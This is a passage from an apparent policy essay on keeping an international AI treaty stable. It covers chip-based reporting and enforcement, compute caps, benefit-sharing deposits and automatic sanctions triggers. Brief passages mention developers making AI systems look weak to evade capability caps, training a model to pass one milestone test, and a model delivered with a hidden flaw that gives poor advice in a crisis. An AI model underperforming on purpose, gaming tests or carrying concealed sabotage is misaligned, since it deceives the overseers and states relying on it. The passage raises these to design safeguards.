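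The model probably understates the leader's temptation to leave the treaty, because it holds the risk of catastrophe fixed. A state that is far ahead has room to slow down and take more care. A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning and a 35 percent risk of catastrophe expects 0.93 from a race, so it stays in the treaty. If giving up part of its lead cut the risk to 20 percent and still left it a 90 percent chance of winning, it would expect 1.08 and leave. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model omits this possibility, but they think it matters only for very weak agreements.

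### Reporting rules after a power shift

Aarne and Petrie think a treaty that relies on reporting would probably be more stable than one that relies on chips to enforce its rules. Reporting leaves every state's chips unrestricted, so if one side starts a forbidden training run, the other can start its own as soon as it finds out, and the cheat gains only a short head start. If chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly found a way around them could race ahead while the others' chips were still restricted. A single software flaw might free a very large number of that state's chips at once.

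They make an exception if even a brief breach could win a decisive advantage, since enforcement would then be safer. But if reports arrived almost in real time, the cheater would have to gain that advantage within hours, which they don't find very plausible at present.

This reasoning is sound for two states that are roughly equal. It relies on the other side's ability to retaliate in kind, and a large lead makes that retaliation much less effective. Even if the follower detects a violation within a minute and abandons the treaty within the hour, a leader that is far enough ahead still has a 95 percent chance of winning the race that follows, so faster detection doesn't help. The leader can also switch all of its chips to prohibited work on the first day.

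An enforcing mechanism doesn't depend on what the follower does in response. To break the treaty, the leader first has to defeat the mechanism or build enough chips without it. Suppose this takes 18 months, and the others use that time to cut off supplies and strengthen their own position, so that the leader's chance of winning falls from 95 to 70 percent. Breaking the treaty is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.95, so the leader stays. But if the leader no longer needs anyone's supplies, the delay may not change its chances at all.

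Worse, a leader that has got round the rules can refuse to sign the update that would release the follower's chips, leaving only the follower bound by the treaty. The designers could let the follower release its chips without the leader's signature, but the follower could then also leave the treaty while everyone else was keeping it.

The two approaches can run on the same device, so the parties could start with reports and add enforcement later. But the leader would have to agree to the change, and it will have less reason to do so the further ahead it gets. The parties would do better to sign enforcement rules now and set a date for them to take effect.

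### New chips, old chips and better algorithms

Rules built into chips apply only to the chips that have them, and the approvers' signatures can't stop a state from making chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states to keep renegotiating which chips must have it.

For now, few places can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three companies make the necessary memory. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last and that China is investing heavily to end it. According to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall column by a former congressman, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. At that rate, a state could add a million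 chips outside the treaty in under eleven months, though Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best.

The second gap is chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. Parties could list the known chips and retrofit some of them, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few guarantees or none. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add flexHEG to the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips no longer mattered for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

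Better algorithms weaken a cap on calculations even if it is perfectly enforced on every chip. In the earlier example, algorithms became three times as efficient every year, so after three years a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger would have achieved at the start. Of the four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that set a strict limit, the lowest limit is 10²⁴ calculations and the next lowest is 10²⁵. Within three years, a run at the lowest limit would achieve more than a run at the next lowest would have achieved at the start.

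The actual rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a slightly less than threefold reduction each year. The range was 5 to 14 months, which over three years would reduce the computing needed by a factor of between 6 and about 150. AI systems now do much more of the research than they did in 2023, so the present rate may be higher.

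The same progress makes it easier to hide a forbidden training run on chips outside the treaty. Suppose such a run needs 270,000 chips at signing. After three years it needs 10,000, which is about the number in the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably identify, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Two years later it needs about 1,100, and a data centre of that size has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten find that control of individual chips holds up much better, because inspectors watch each chip separately, however few a run requires.

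But lowering the cap requires the leader's signature under Aarne and Petrie's basic design, and a leader whose researchers have just found a better method has good reason not to sign. The parties could instead begin by signing a schedule for lowering the cap, which the chips would apply using their own clocks. If the cap fell too slowly, it would still allow work it was meant to prevent, but lowering it too quickly would eventually stop ordinary commercial work.

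Aarne and Petrie think controls on chips can still work as algorithms improve. They argue that better algorithms also help those with the most chips, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger systems to defend against weaker ones, so governments only need to keep control of the frontier. This is reassuring about a terrorist group with a few hundred chips, but much less so for a country that is behind and worries about the leader, because the leader's systems are the frontier.

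Caps on training also miss later improvements to a model. Ansari notes that developers can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, or by training it further, which typically takes less than 1 percent as many calculations as the original training. They can also train a model below the cap to imitate a larger one.

### Openness and security

Monitoring has often been the obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. They trace this problem through the interwar arms races, the Cold War and the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would gain from one.

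AI has a severe version of this problem, because an inspector who studied a training run closely enough to check it might also learn how to copy it. FlexHEG is a device meant to avoid that by checking the run and issuing a signed statement, such as "this run stayed below the cap", without revealing the model or the data. Aarne and Petrie imagine military data centres, cut off from all outside networks, that release only short statements of this kind.

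The method works only for rules that a machine can check. Counting calculations is fairly easy, but a chip cannot detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to attack. A cap on what a model can do is harder to check, because the best available tests may need people to question the model. So a device can check caps on computation most privately, but better algorithms make those caps less effective.

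States would still have to accept some physical openness, because inspectors would need to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. This requires a register of who owns the chips and preferably where they are. A state that fears sabotage might see the register as a list of targets. Location checks reveal less, because they place a chip only within a circle several hundred kilometres across, which is too imprecise for aiming a missile.

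Put to the five tests, reporting rules and enforcing rules fail in different places.

| Test | Reporting rules | Enforcing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the thing? | The leader holds the chips, and the others hold records | The leader holds the chips, and the others hold keys it needs to change the rules |
| Does it keep its value to the leader? | The chips do, but a breach doesn't cost the leader any of them | Yes, until newer chips outclass them |
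| How long would substitution take? | No time, since the same chips can break the rules tomorrow | As long as it takes to build enough chips without the mechanism |
| Who must act, and could the leader stop them? | The other states, whose response a strong leader can ignore | Nobody, unless the leader defeats the mechanism |
| Would others see a breach in time? | Quickly on covered chips, perhaps never on hidden ones | Perhaps only at the next inspection, and perhaps never on hidden chips |

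Rules that chips enforce themselves can keep working after other parties lose the power to punish violations, so they are one of the few devices that could still bind a leader in stage three. They work as a foreclosure guarantee for a limited time, because the leader can't use its existing chips for what the treaty forbids but can eventually replace them.

### What exists in late 2026

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least ready. Ansari judges that governments can already use physical inspections and export controls, and that location checks by software need only ordinary engineering. FlexHEG, tamper-resistant counters and off-switches still need research. Nobody has prototyped a system that starts a training run only when several governments have signed for it. Transformer reports that location checks already have commercial uses and that developers have demonstrated them on H100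 chips.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. If chipmakers began work in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that older chips would stop mattering between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Retrofitted parts and new firmware could come sooner but would give weaker protection.

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the American Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), which quotes the committee's text, points out that the definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers periodic on-site audits as well as location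 checks, and that the Commerce Department would choose which method to require. The department would have a year to choose. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* nevertheless repeats supporters' claim that the bill requires location checks. ZDNet Korea adds that the bill doesn't force chipmakers to include location tracking or a remote off-switch, and lets the commerce secretary waive some of its rules to protect American competitiveness.

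By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared the bill for the final version in early December. Both houses still have to pass the defence act, which they have done every year for half a century. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the mechanisms the bill requires "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

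The act won't restrain the United States even if it becomes law, because it covers American chips abroad but not those in American data centres, and it gives no other government a key or a veto. It might still pay for parts that a treaty could use, such as chips that can prove their identity and the servers that time their replies.

Building rules into chips might also speed up the search for substitutes. According to the Townhall column, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building a supply chain without American parts and advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, after the initials of the export rules. The columnist voted for the 1998 law and now opposes the chip bills, so he is not a neutral source, but the precedent is relevant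 to a treaty because a rule attached to a product gives customers a reason to buy or build one without it.

Beijing already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. Aarne and Petrie mention a possible precedent, speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. China is also buying fewer American chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling it the H200, the most advanced model that the export rules allowed. A treaty would therefore have to cover Chinese-made chips too, and Washington would have as much reason to suspect a mechanism from Huawei as Beijing has to suspect one from Nvidia.

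Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification and put both in every device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so a hidden flaw in one would be useless without a matching flaw in the other. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the cost of the protection from about 5 to about 10 percent of the chip's price. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices, for a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 that someone had secretly altered. The two governments would have to agree on a design and open their factories to each other's inspectors while each still thought it might lose the race.

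## Deposits and benefits placed beyond the leader's reach

Rules built into chips stop restraining a leader once it has enough chips without those rules. A treaty can also put some of the leader's wealth where the leader would lose it by breaking the treaty, or give some to the follower before anyone has a lead.

People use "benefit-sharing" for deposits, for benefits delivered early, and for a weaker commitment, a pledge to share later. Suppose the eventual leader agrees to give the follower 1 percent of its national output every year once AI has made it much richer. If the leader only promises to pay, it keeps control of everything it has pledged. It could back the promise with a deposit, held by a third party, that it forfeits if the payments stop. Or it could give the follower something useful now, such as chips or a working copy of its best model, while neither side knows who will lead.

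*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the proceeds. It warns that leading states could renege, and that a country that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before.

### Why an early pledge is easy to make

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Once one has won, it no longer has an incentive to share.

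The argument assumes that a state values the first part of the prize more than the last. Suppose each state values its share at the square root of that share, so that everything is worth 1, four-fifths is worth 0.89 and one-fifth is worth 0.45. Two states agree that the winner will give the loser one-fifth. A state with an even chance of winning expects 0.67 with the deal and 0.50 without it. A state prefers the deal until its chance of winning passes about 81 percent, so even a clear favourite has reason to sign. But a state that has already won gets 1 by keeping everything and only 0.89 by honouring the deal.

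The most detailed pledge of this kind is meant for companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount depends on the firm's profit relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world product, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. In the paper's example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, owes $24 billion in the 1 percent bracket and $464 billion in the 20 percent bracket, or about a tenth of its profit in total.

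The clause costs little to sign because a windfall is so unlikely. For a firm with a 1 percent chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected present cost at about $650 million. Their stated assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion, but either figure is within a few times the $447 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. However, nobody learns whether a firm will pay until the sums are enormous. The low first bracket reduces this problem. Payments would begin when a firm's annual profit reached 0.1 percent of world product, now roughly $120 billion, a level the most profitable technology companies have already reached. Other countries could see whether the small payments arrived while the firm still needed foreign customers.

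The clause would be a contract under the law of the firm's own country. O'Keefe and colleagues think American law would let directors sign it, because courts judge a corporate decision by its expected cost when it was made. They worry that firms will evade the clause with accounting tricks or break it openly. A rival government also has to worry that the firm's own government can change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause might release firms whose combined tax and clause payments passed a reasonable threshold. A government could then stop most of the money going abroad by raising taxes.

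### When to return a deposit, and how large to make it

An escrow is an asset that a third party holds and releases or forfeits according to agreed conditions. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with using one to restrain a leader: when the leader gets the asset back, how much it must deposit, and whether it could seize the asset.

Chips in a foreign data centre avoid the problem of a leader that waits for its refund and then breaks its word. Patell and Guest also suggest returning the deposit a set time after the leader's AI reaches an agreed milestone, which would give the follower, say, ten years to negotiate a new settlement or catch up. A common problem with testing AI systems is that a cap on capability gives developers a reason to make their systems look weak. This proposal would remove that problem, because the refund clock doesn't start until the system passes. The follower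 would instead have to guard against a leader that trained a system to do well on that one test so it could claim the milestone early.

The size of the deposit is a harder problem. Ten percent of an economy the size of America's, about $30 trillion, is $3 trillion. Suppose AI then makes that economy grow by 30 percent a year, a rate no large economy has ever sustained.

| Years after signing | Leader's economy | Deposit as a share of it | One year's payment of 1% to the follower |
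|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 trillion | 10% | $0.3 trillion |
| 3 | $66 trillion | 4.6% | $0.7 trillion |
| 5 | $111 trillion | 2.7% | $1.1 trillion |
| 10 | $414 trillion | 0.7% | $4.1 trillion |

At signing, the deposit is worth ten annual payments. From the ninth year on, the leader saves more by skipping one payment than it would lose by forfeiting the whole deposit. Interest of 5 percent a year barely helps, leaving the deposit worth only 1.2 percent of the economy by the tenth year. With ordinary growth of 3 percent and no interest, it would still be worth 7.4 percent, so the deposit loses its force mainly under rapid growth, which is the situation it was meant for.

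Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A government might be very reluctant to lose its founding documents, but it would probably still give them up for world dominance. The deposit could instead grow with the economy, like a fixed share of chips kept abroad. In the example, the leader would have to add $0.9 trillion in the first year and $9.5 trillion in the tenth to keep the deposit at 10 percent, and its government would have to agree to each payment. If the leader stopped paying, the deposit's share of the economy would halve in less than three years. But everyone would see the missed payment, so an indexed deposit would at least warn the follower while the leader still had a substantial sum to lose.

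The leader might not need force to get a financial deposit back. If the deposit consisted of the leader's own government bonds, the leader could refuse to repay them. If it consisted of dollars, the United States could pressure the banks that handle them. A deposit beyond the leader's reach would have to be in gold, foreign assets or goods outside its territory, and $3 trillion would be a very large amount of any of these.

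### Iran's duty to top up an account

The Algiers Accords of January 1981, which ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran, included a deposit with a duty to replenish it. Iran freed 52 Americans, and the United States released frozen Iranian assets. The two countries also set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims, most of them from American companies that had lost property or contracts in the Iranian revolution.

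To make sure the companies would be paid, the accords put up to $1 billion of the released money into a security account. Algeria's central bank controlled the account, and a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the funds. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to bring it back up to that level, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award.

The initial money came directly from assets that the United States had frozen, so Iran never had to decide to send it. The account helped the tribunal pay American claimants more than $2 billion. But late in 1992 the balance fell below $500 million, and Iran did not restore it. The United States complained to the tribunal, which ruled in December 2000 that Iran had been in breach for eight years, but the tribunal had no way to collect the money.

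Iran was much the weaker party, so its default may be better evidence about American leverage than about how a leader would behave. American conduct is evidence that a leader would keep its promises. Iran released the hostages on the day Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter, when some of the Iranian money was still in American banks. Reagan's administration reviewed the accords and kept to them, and the banks transferred that money in the summer, months after the release. Half of it went to the security account that benefited American companies, which made the promise easier to keep.

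### A share in the leader's companies

The follower could own part of whatever makes the leader rich, so its stake would gain value as the leader grew richer, without further deposits. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies rather than governments develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work), and that people and governments everywhere be allowed to buy shares in those companies. Even rival powers could invest, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent.

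Bostrom relies on property rights because courts, businesses and voters already respect them, whereas a new international body would have no track record. Wealthy and powerful shareholders in America would also have a personal reason to resist any government that tried to seize the AI company. He expects rivals to keep their own AI projects, but thinks a stake in the American ones might make them somewhat less desperate to win.

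A share of a company's profits can come with a much smaller share of control. Bostrom's illustrative scheme gives ordinary shares one vote each and founders' shares 1,000. If a company had 900 million ordinary shares and 1 million founders' shares, a country that bought ordinary shares amounting to 20 percent of all shares would have 9.5 percent of the votes. The founders would have 53 percent of the votes with about 0.1 percent of the shares.

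The leader's government could also tax away most of the profit without taking anyone's shares. If the company earned $1 trillion before tax, a 20 percent shareholder's portion of the after-tax profit would be $158 billion at the current US federal rate of 21 percent. If Congress raised the rate on AI companies to 80 percent, that portion would fall to $40 billion. Bostrom wants governments to promise not to impose confiscatory taxes, ideally in laws and treaties, but the follower would then again depend on the leader keeping a promise.

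American courts might not protect a foreign shareholder. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, decided in July 1981, the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to cancel court orders that an engineering company had obtained against Iranian property in the United States. The president cancelled them to carry out the Algiers Accords, and so kept a promise to a foreign state, but a later president could try to use emergency powers against a foreign shareholder.

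Bostrom acknowledges this danger and lists ways to reduce it. The company could place some data centres and copies of its models in other countries, which could seize them if Washington broke its word. It could also fit its American data centres with remote off-switches. For example, nine countries might each hold a key, and the data centres would keep running only while at least four of them sent a signed message. Any six could then shut the data centres down by staying silent, but no country could do it alone. These safeguards again rely on shared custody and rules built into hardware, and they have the same weaknesses once the leader can build data centres without the switches. Without these safeguards, a follower that buys shares in the leader's companies has mainly put its own money within the leader's reach.

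### Russia's frozen reserves

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it held much of its central bank's reserves where its rivals could freeze them. Within days, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the $640 billion total. That was about a sixth of Russia's annual output, a larger fraction than the 10 percent deposit in the sizing example, but losing it did not make Russia withdraw. Nobody had told Russia beforehand that an invasion would cost it the reserves, so the case doesn't show whether an announced forfeit would have deterred the invasion.

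The European Union holds about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. EU governments froze the money almost at once but found it very hard to go further. In 2024 they began to take the profits that Euroclear earned on the cash, and the G7 countries used such profits to back $50 billion in loans to Ukraine. On 12 December 2025 the EU banned the return of the assets indefinitely, so that it no longer needed a unanimous vote every six months to keep them frozen. A week later its leaders failed to agree on lending the money itself to Ukraine. Belgium feared that it would have to face Russia's legal claims and retaliation alone, so the leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Russia's central bank was suing Euroclear in Moscow for 18.2 trillion roubles, about $230 billion. At the end of 2025 Russia still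 owned the reserves but could not use them.

A holder may freeze a deposit quickly but be very slow to declare it forfeited, even when it is angry with the owner and could use the money. A leader that expected only a freeze might hope to get its deposit back in a later settlement. The parties would therefore have to agree at signing on exactly what triggers forfeiture and where the money goes.

A follower that accepts Bostrom's offer also risks a freeze like the one on Russia's reserves. A Chinese state fund could legally own 20 percent of an American AI company for decades and receive no dividends. Governments that saw Russia lose access to its reserves will probably be warier of placing trillions of dollars abroad, whether as shares or as a deposit.

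### Royalties from the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is an unusually close precedent for sharing wealth that nobody can yet extract. It declares deep-seabed minerals beyond any country's jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". An International Seabed Authority licenses mining there and is supposed to share the proceeds. For mining on a coastal state's continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore, the convention sets the payments itself. The state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1 percent of the value produced in the sixth year, rising by a point a year to 7 percent from the twelfth year on. A site that produced $2 billion a year would yield $20 million in the sixth year and $140 million a year from the twelfth.

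The United States objected to the deep-seabed rules and refused to sign. In 1994 the other governments adopted an agreement that removed much of what Washington disliked, including the requirement that mining companies transfer their technology. President Clinton signed it, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for deep-sea mining under an American law of 1980, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. The Authority objected that no state may do this on its own, but it had no means of stopping the United States. Commercial mining had not yet begun, so the Authority had collected no royalties from it.

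The United States never joined the convention, so it broke no promise to share. The episode shows what can happen when the likely leader stays out. The other parties gave up the technology transfer to bring the United States in, but it still did not join. Their remaining sanction is to refuse to buy the metals, which works only while American miners need foreign smelters or customers.

Part of the bargain has already been carried out. A company from a richer country that wants an exploration contract generally has to survey enough seabed for two mines and give the International Seabed Authority its data on both halves. The Authority then keeps one half in reserve, mainly for developing countries. It would still have the survey data if the United States issued its own mining licence, though an American mine might make the reserved site less valuable.

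In the Iranian and seabed cases, benefits that had already been transferred served their purpose, while obligations that required further action by the party that owed them lapsed or have yet to produce any payment. Russia lost the use of reserves it already owned, so a follower needs possession of the benefit as well as ownership. Three cases can't prove a general rule, and Washington's conduct in 1981 is a counterexample. But a follower can't count on the leader having as convenient a reason to pay as Washington had then.

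### Benefits the follower already holds

Early delivery makes a breach less harmful to the follower. It doesn't punish the leader for breaking the treaty, because the leader has already given up what it delivered. In the earlier example, the follower would lose 20 in a war and 100 if exploited, so it tolerated a risk of exploitation of up to 20 percent. If it already had enough AI to keep its economy running and defend its networks, it might lose only 50 if exploited, and it would tolerate a risk of up to 40 percent.

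The follower would gain most from the leader's own AI models. Aarne and Petrie suggest a sharing arrangement in which the leader would deliver these models to secure chips in the follower's data centres and could not take them back. The leader would encrypt the weights so that only those chips could read them. The delivery would be irrevocable only if the leader kept no off-switch. But under Aarne and Petrie's own design for chip rules, the chips can lock down when a set of rules expires. The parties would therefore have to let the delivered models run under the fallback rules, which always remain in force.

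Delivering benefits has a drawback that pledges and deposits avoid. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology brings the lagging state close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Cash would help the follower's AI research less than chips or algorithms would, and a finished model that can't be copied falls somewhere in between. Sharing a model is also a security risk for the leader, because a model that can find flaws in the follower's software can find them in the leader's.

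Under the five tests, the three kinds of benefit-sharing differ most in who holds the asset and who has to act.

| Test | Pledge to share later | Deposit | Benefits already delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the thing? | The leader | A third party that the leader may pressure or raid | The follower |
| Does it keep its value to the leader? | The money the leader saves by not paying grows with its economy | Only if the leader keeps adding to it | It is no longer the leader's to lose |
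| How long would substitution take? | No time | Days of output, once the economy has grown enough | The leader can outclass the delivered models but can't take them back by building new ones |
| Who must act, and could the leader stop them? | The leader's own courts and officials | The holder, which may hesitate for years | Nobody, while the benefit works without the leader's help |
| Would others see a breach in time? | When a payment fails to arrive | Earlier, if the leader misses a top-up | At once if a service stops, perhaps never if the model has a hidden flaw |

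### What the follower could still lose

Goods wear out after they are delivered. If a tenth of the follower's chips failed every year and the leader would not sell replacements, 59 percent would be left after five years and 35 percent after ten. Ukraine would have had the same problem if it had kept its warheads, which needed Russian servicing. A follower that can make even mediocre chips is much better off, because it can keep running an old model on them if the licence allows it.

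Software needs repairs as well. If a model stays in service for years, someone will eventually find a way round its safeguards or a flaw that lets outsiders control it. If only the leader could change the weights, the follower would have to choose between running a model with a known vulnerability and switching it off. The leader could also have hidden something in the model before delivery, such as a tendency to give poor advice in a crisis. The follower's engineers could test how the model behaves but not inspect its weights, because the secure chips keep them sealed. The parties could deposit a readable copy of the weights with someone both trust, to be opened if the leader stopped supplying repairs, though the leader would then risk a leak.

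Newer models would be the greatest loss. The leader can't deliver a model before it is built, so it can only promise future ones. Dennis and colleagues point out that powerful states could use shared benefits to extract concessions, and a leader that supplied a new model each year could do this by threatening to skip one. Terms of delivery can have a similar effect. Some technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had intellectual-property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt or build on what they received.

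A follower would do better to bargain for the right to use a delivered model in its own AI research than for a long list of future models, because that right would let it make some of its own replacements and repairs after the leader stopped cooperating. The leader has the most reason to refuse this, because agreeing would give its rival the means to catch up, and the leader will refuse more firmly once it is clearly ahead.

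## Penalties and exits that operate without a new decision

European governments froze Russia's reserves within days but were still arguing almost four years later about what to do with them. An automatic trigger is meant to settle that kind of argument when the treaty is signed, by specifying a consequence that follows from a defined fact without a new decision.

Every trigger has a fact that sets it off, an instrument that detects the fact, someone or something that judges the reading, a means of carrying out the consequence, and usually a way to stop it. In a fire sprinkler, the fact is heat. A glass bulb in the nozzle bursts at about 68°C, so the bulb is both the instrument and the judge. Water pressure then forces the water out, and firefighters can stop it by closing a valve. Nobody in the building can block the release, though anyone can trigger it with a cigarette lighter. Under an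 AI treaty, the fact might be a training run above a cap, the instrument a counter on the chips, the judge an inspectorate, and the consequence the loss of a deposit.

Unlike an automatic penalty, a threat requires a new decision after the breach, and the party that made it may no longer want to carry it out. King Stephen, for example, spared John Marshal's son. Sanctions that need a vote also depend on a new decision, which a veto can block in the UN Security Council. Some AI companies have "if-then" safety policies, which promise extra safeguards or a delay if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. But the company sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. A treaty improves on this only if the leading party controls less of the process.

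### How snapback reversed the vote

The best test of such a trigger is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this problem by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

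1. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance".
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed a resolution to do so within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
3. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions came back into force at midnight after the thirtieth day.

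A Security Council resolution needs at least nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Iran's supporters on the Council could have blocked a resolution that imposed sanctions, but under Resolution 2231 they had to pass one to keep sanctions off, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. An AI treaty could use the same procedure against a leading state that has a veto, because its veto would bring the penalty back instead of blocking it.

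### What held and what failed

Iran began to depart from the deal's limits in 2019, the year after the United States left it. In an August 2025 letter, France, Germany and Britain (the E3) cited more than 60 reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a uranium stockpile more than 40 times the agreed limit (E3, 2025). They gave formal notice on 28 August. The Security Council voted down a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*.

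Russia and China couldn't prevent this, but they refused to recognise it. They argued that the Western governments had lost the right to use the mechanism by breaking the deal themselves, and that Resolution 2231 had in any case expired on 18 October 2025. Iran repeated the argument about expiry in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

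The dispute has paralysed the committee that should oversee the sanctions. By September 2026 the committee still had no chair, and Russia and China had rejected all eight experts whom UN officials proposed in April to monitor compliance, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, which had 11 votes in favour. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The Western powers may set up their own monitoring team, as they did after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

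The reversed vote made the sanctions law again over the objections of two permanent members. Carrying them out went badly because the drafters had reversed only that vote. Choosing a chair still needed agreement among the members, and renewing the experts' mandate still needed a resolution that Russia could veto. An AI treaty could avoid this by naming the first chair and inspectors in its text and keeping them in office until the parties agreed on successors, though it still couldn't make a large country stop trading with the offender.

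The way breaches were judged was also weak. A participant could start the countdown based only on its own belief that Iran was in breach, so opponents could attack the countries that gave notice instead of the evidence. The countdown didn't start automatically either. The Europeans waited six years and then started it seven weeks before the resolution expired. They had some reason to wait, because restoring the sanctions would use up their one large penalty and probably end the deal.

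Inspections broke down separately from the return of sanctions. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that it still could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power station. The 2025 attacks and the war that began in February 2026 make it very hard to tell whether the returned sanctions have changed Iran's behaviour.

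The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 may matter more for an AI treaty than anything Iran did. The deal's snapback provision could restore sanctions only on Iran, so the United States, the strongest party, left without any automatic penalty. The triggers for automatic penalties in an AI treaty would have to apply to every party.

### The clauses that released the other navies

The naval treaties between the world wars had provisions that took effect without a decision by a court or committee. The Washington treaty of 1922 was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and was soon designing the battleship *Yamato*, which was far larger than the treaty allowed. Construction began in November 1937.

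The London treaty of 1930, which added limits on smaller warships, had an escalator clause. Each party could decide for itself that new ships built by a country outside those limits threatened its security. It could then exceed its own limits after telling the other parties, who could build in proportion.

The second London treaty, signed by Britain, the United States and France in 1936, had a more automatic version. It capped battleship guns at 14 inches, rising to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the cap by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the cap rose. The United States switched its new *North Carolina* class to 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next battleships and kept them to avoid delay.

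Ship size was harder to check. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships above their limit of 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer. They treated the refusal as evidence that it was, and by the end of June they had raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The same rule is useful for any trigger that can't be checked without the other side's cooperation. The governments were right that Japan was exceeding the limit but badly underestimated by how much, since *Yamato* displaced more than 60,000 tons.

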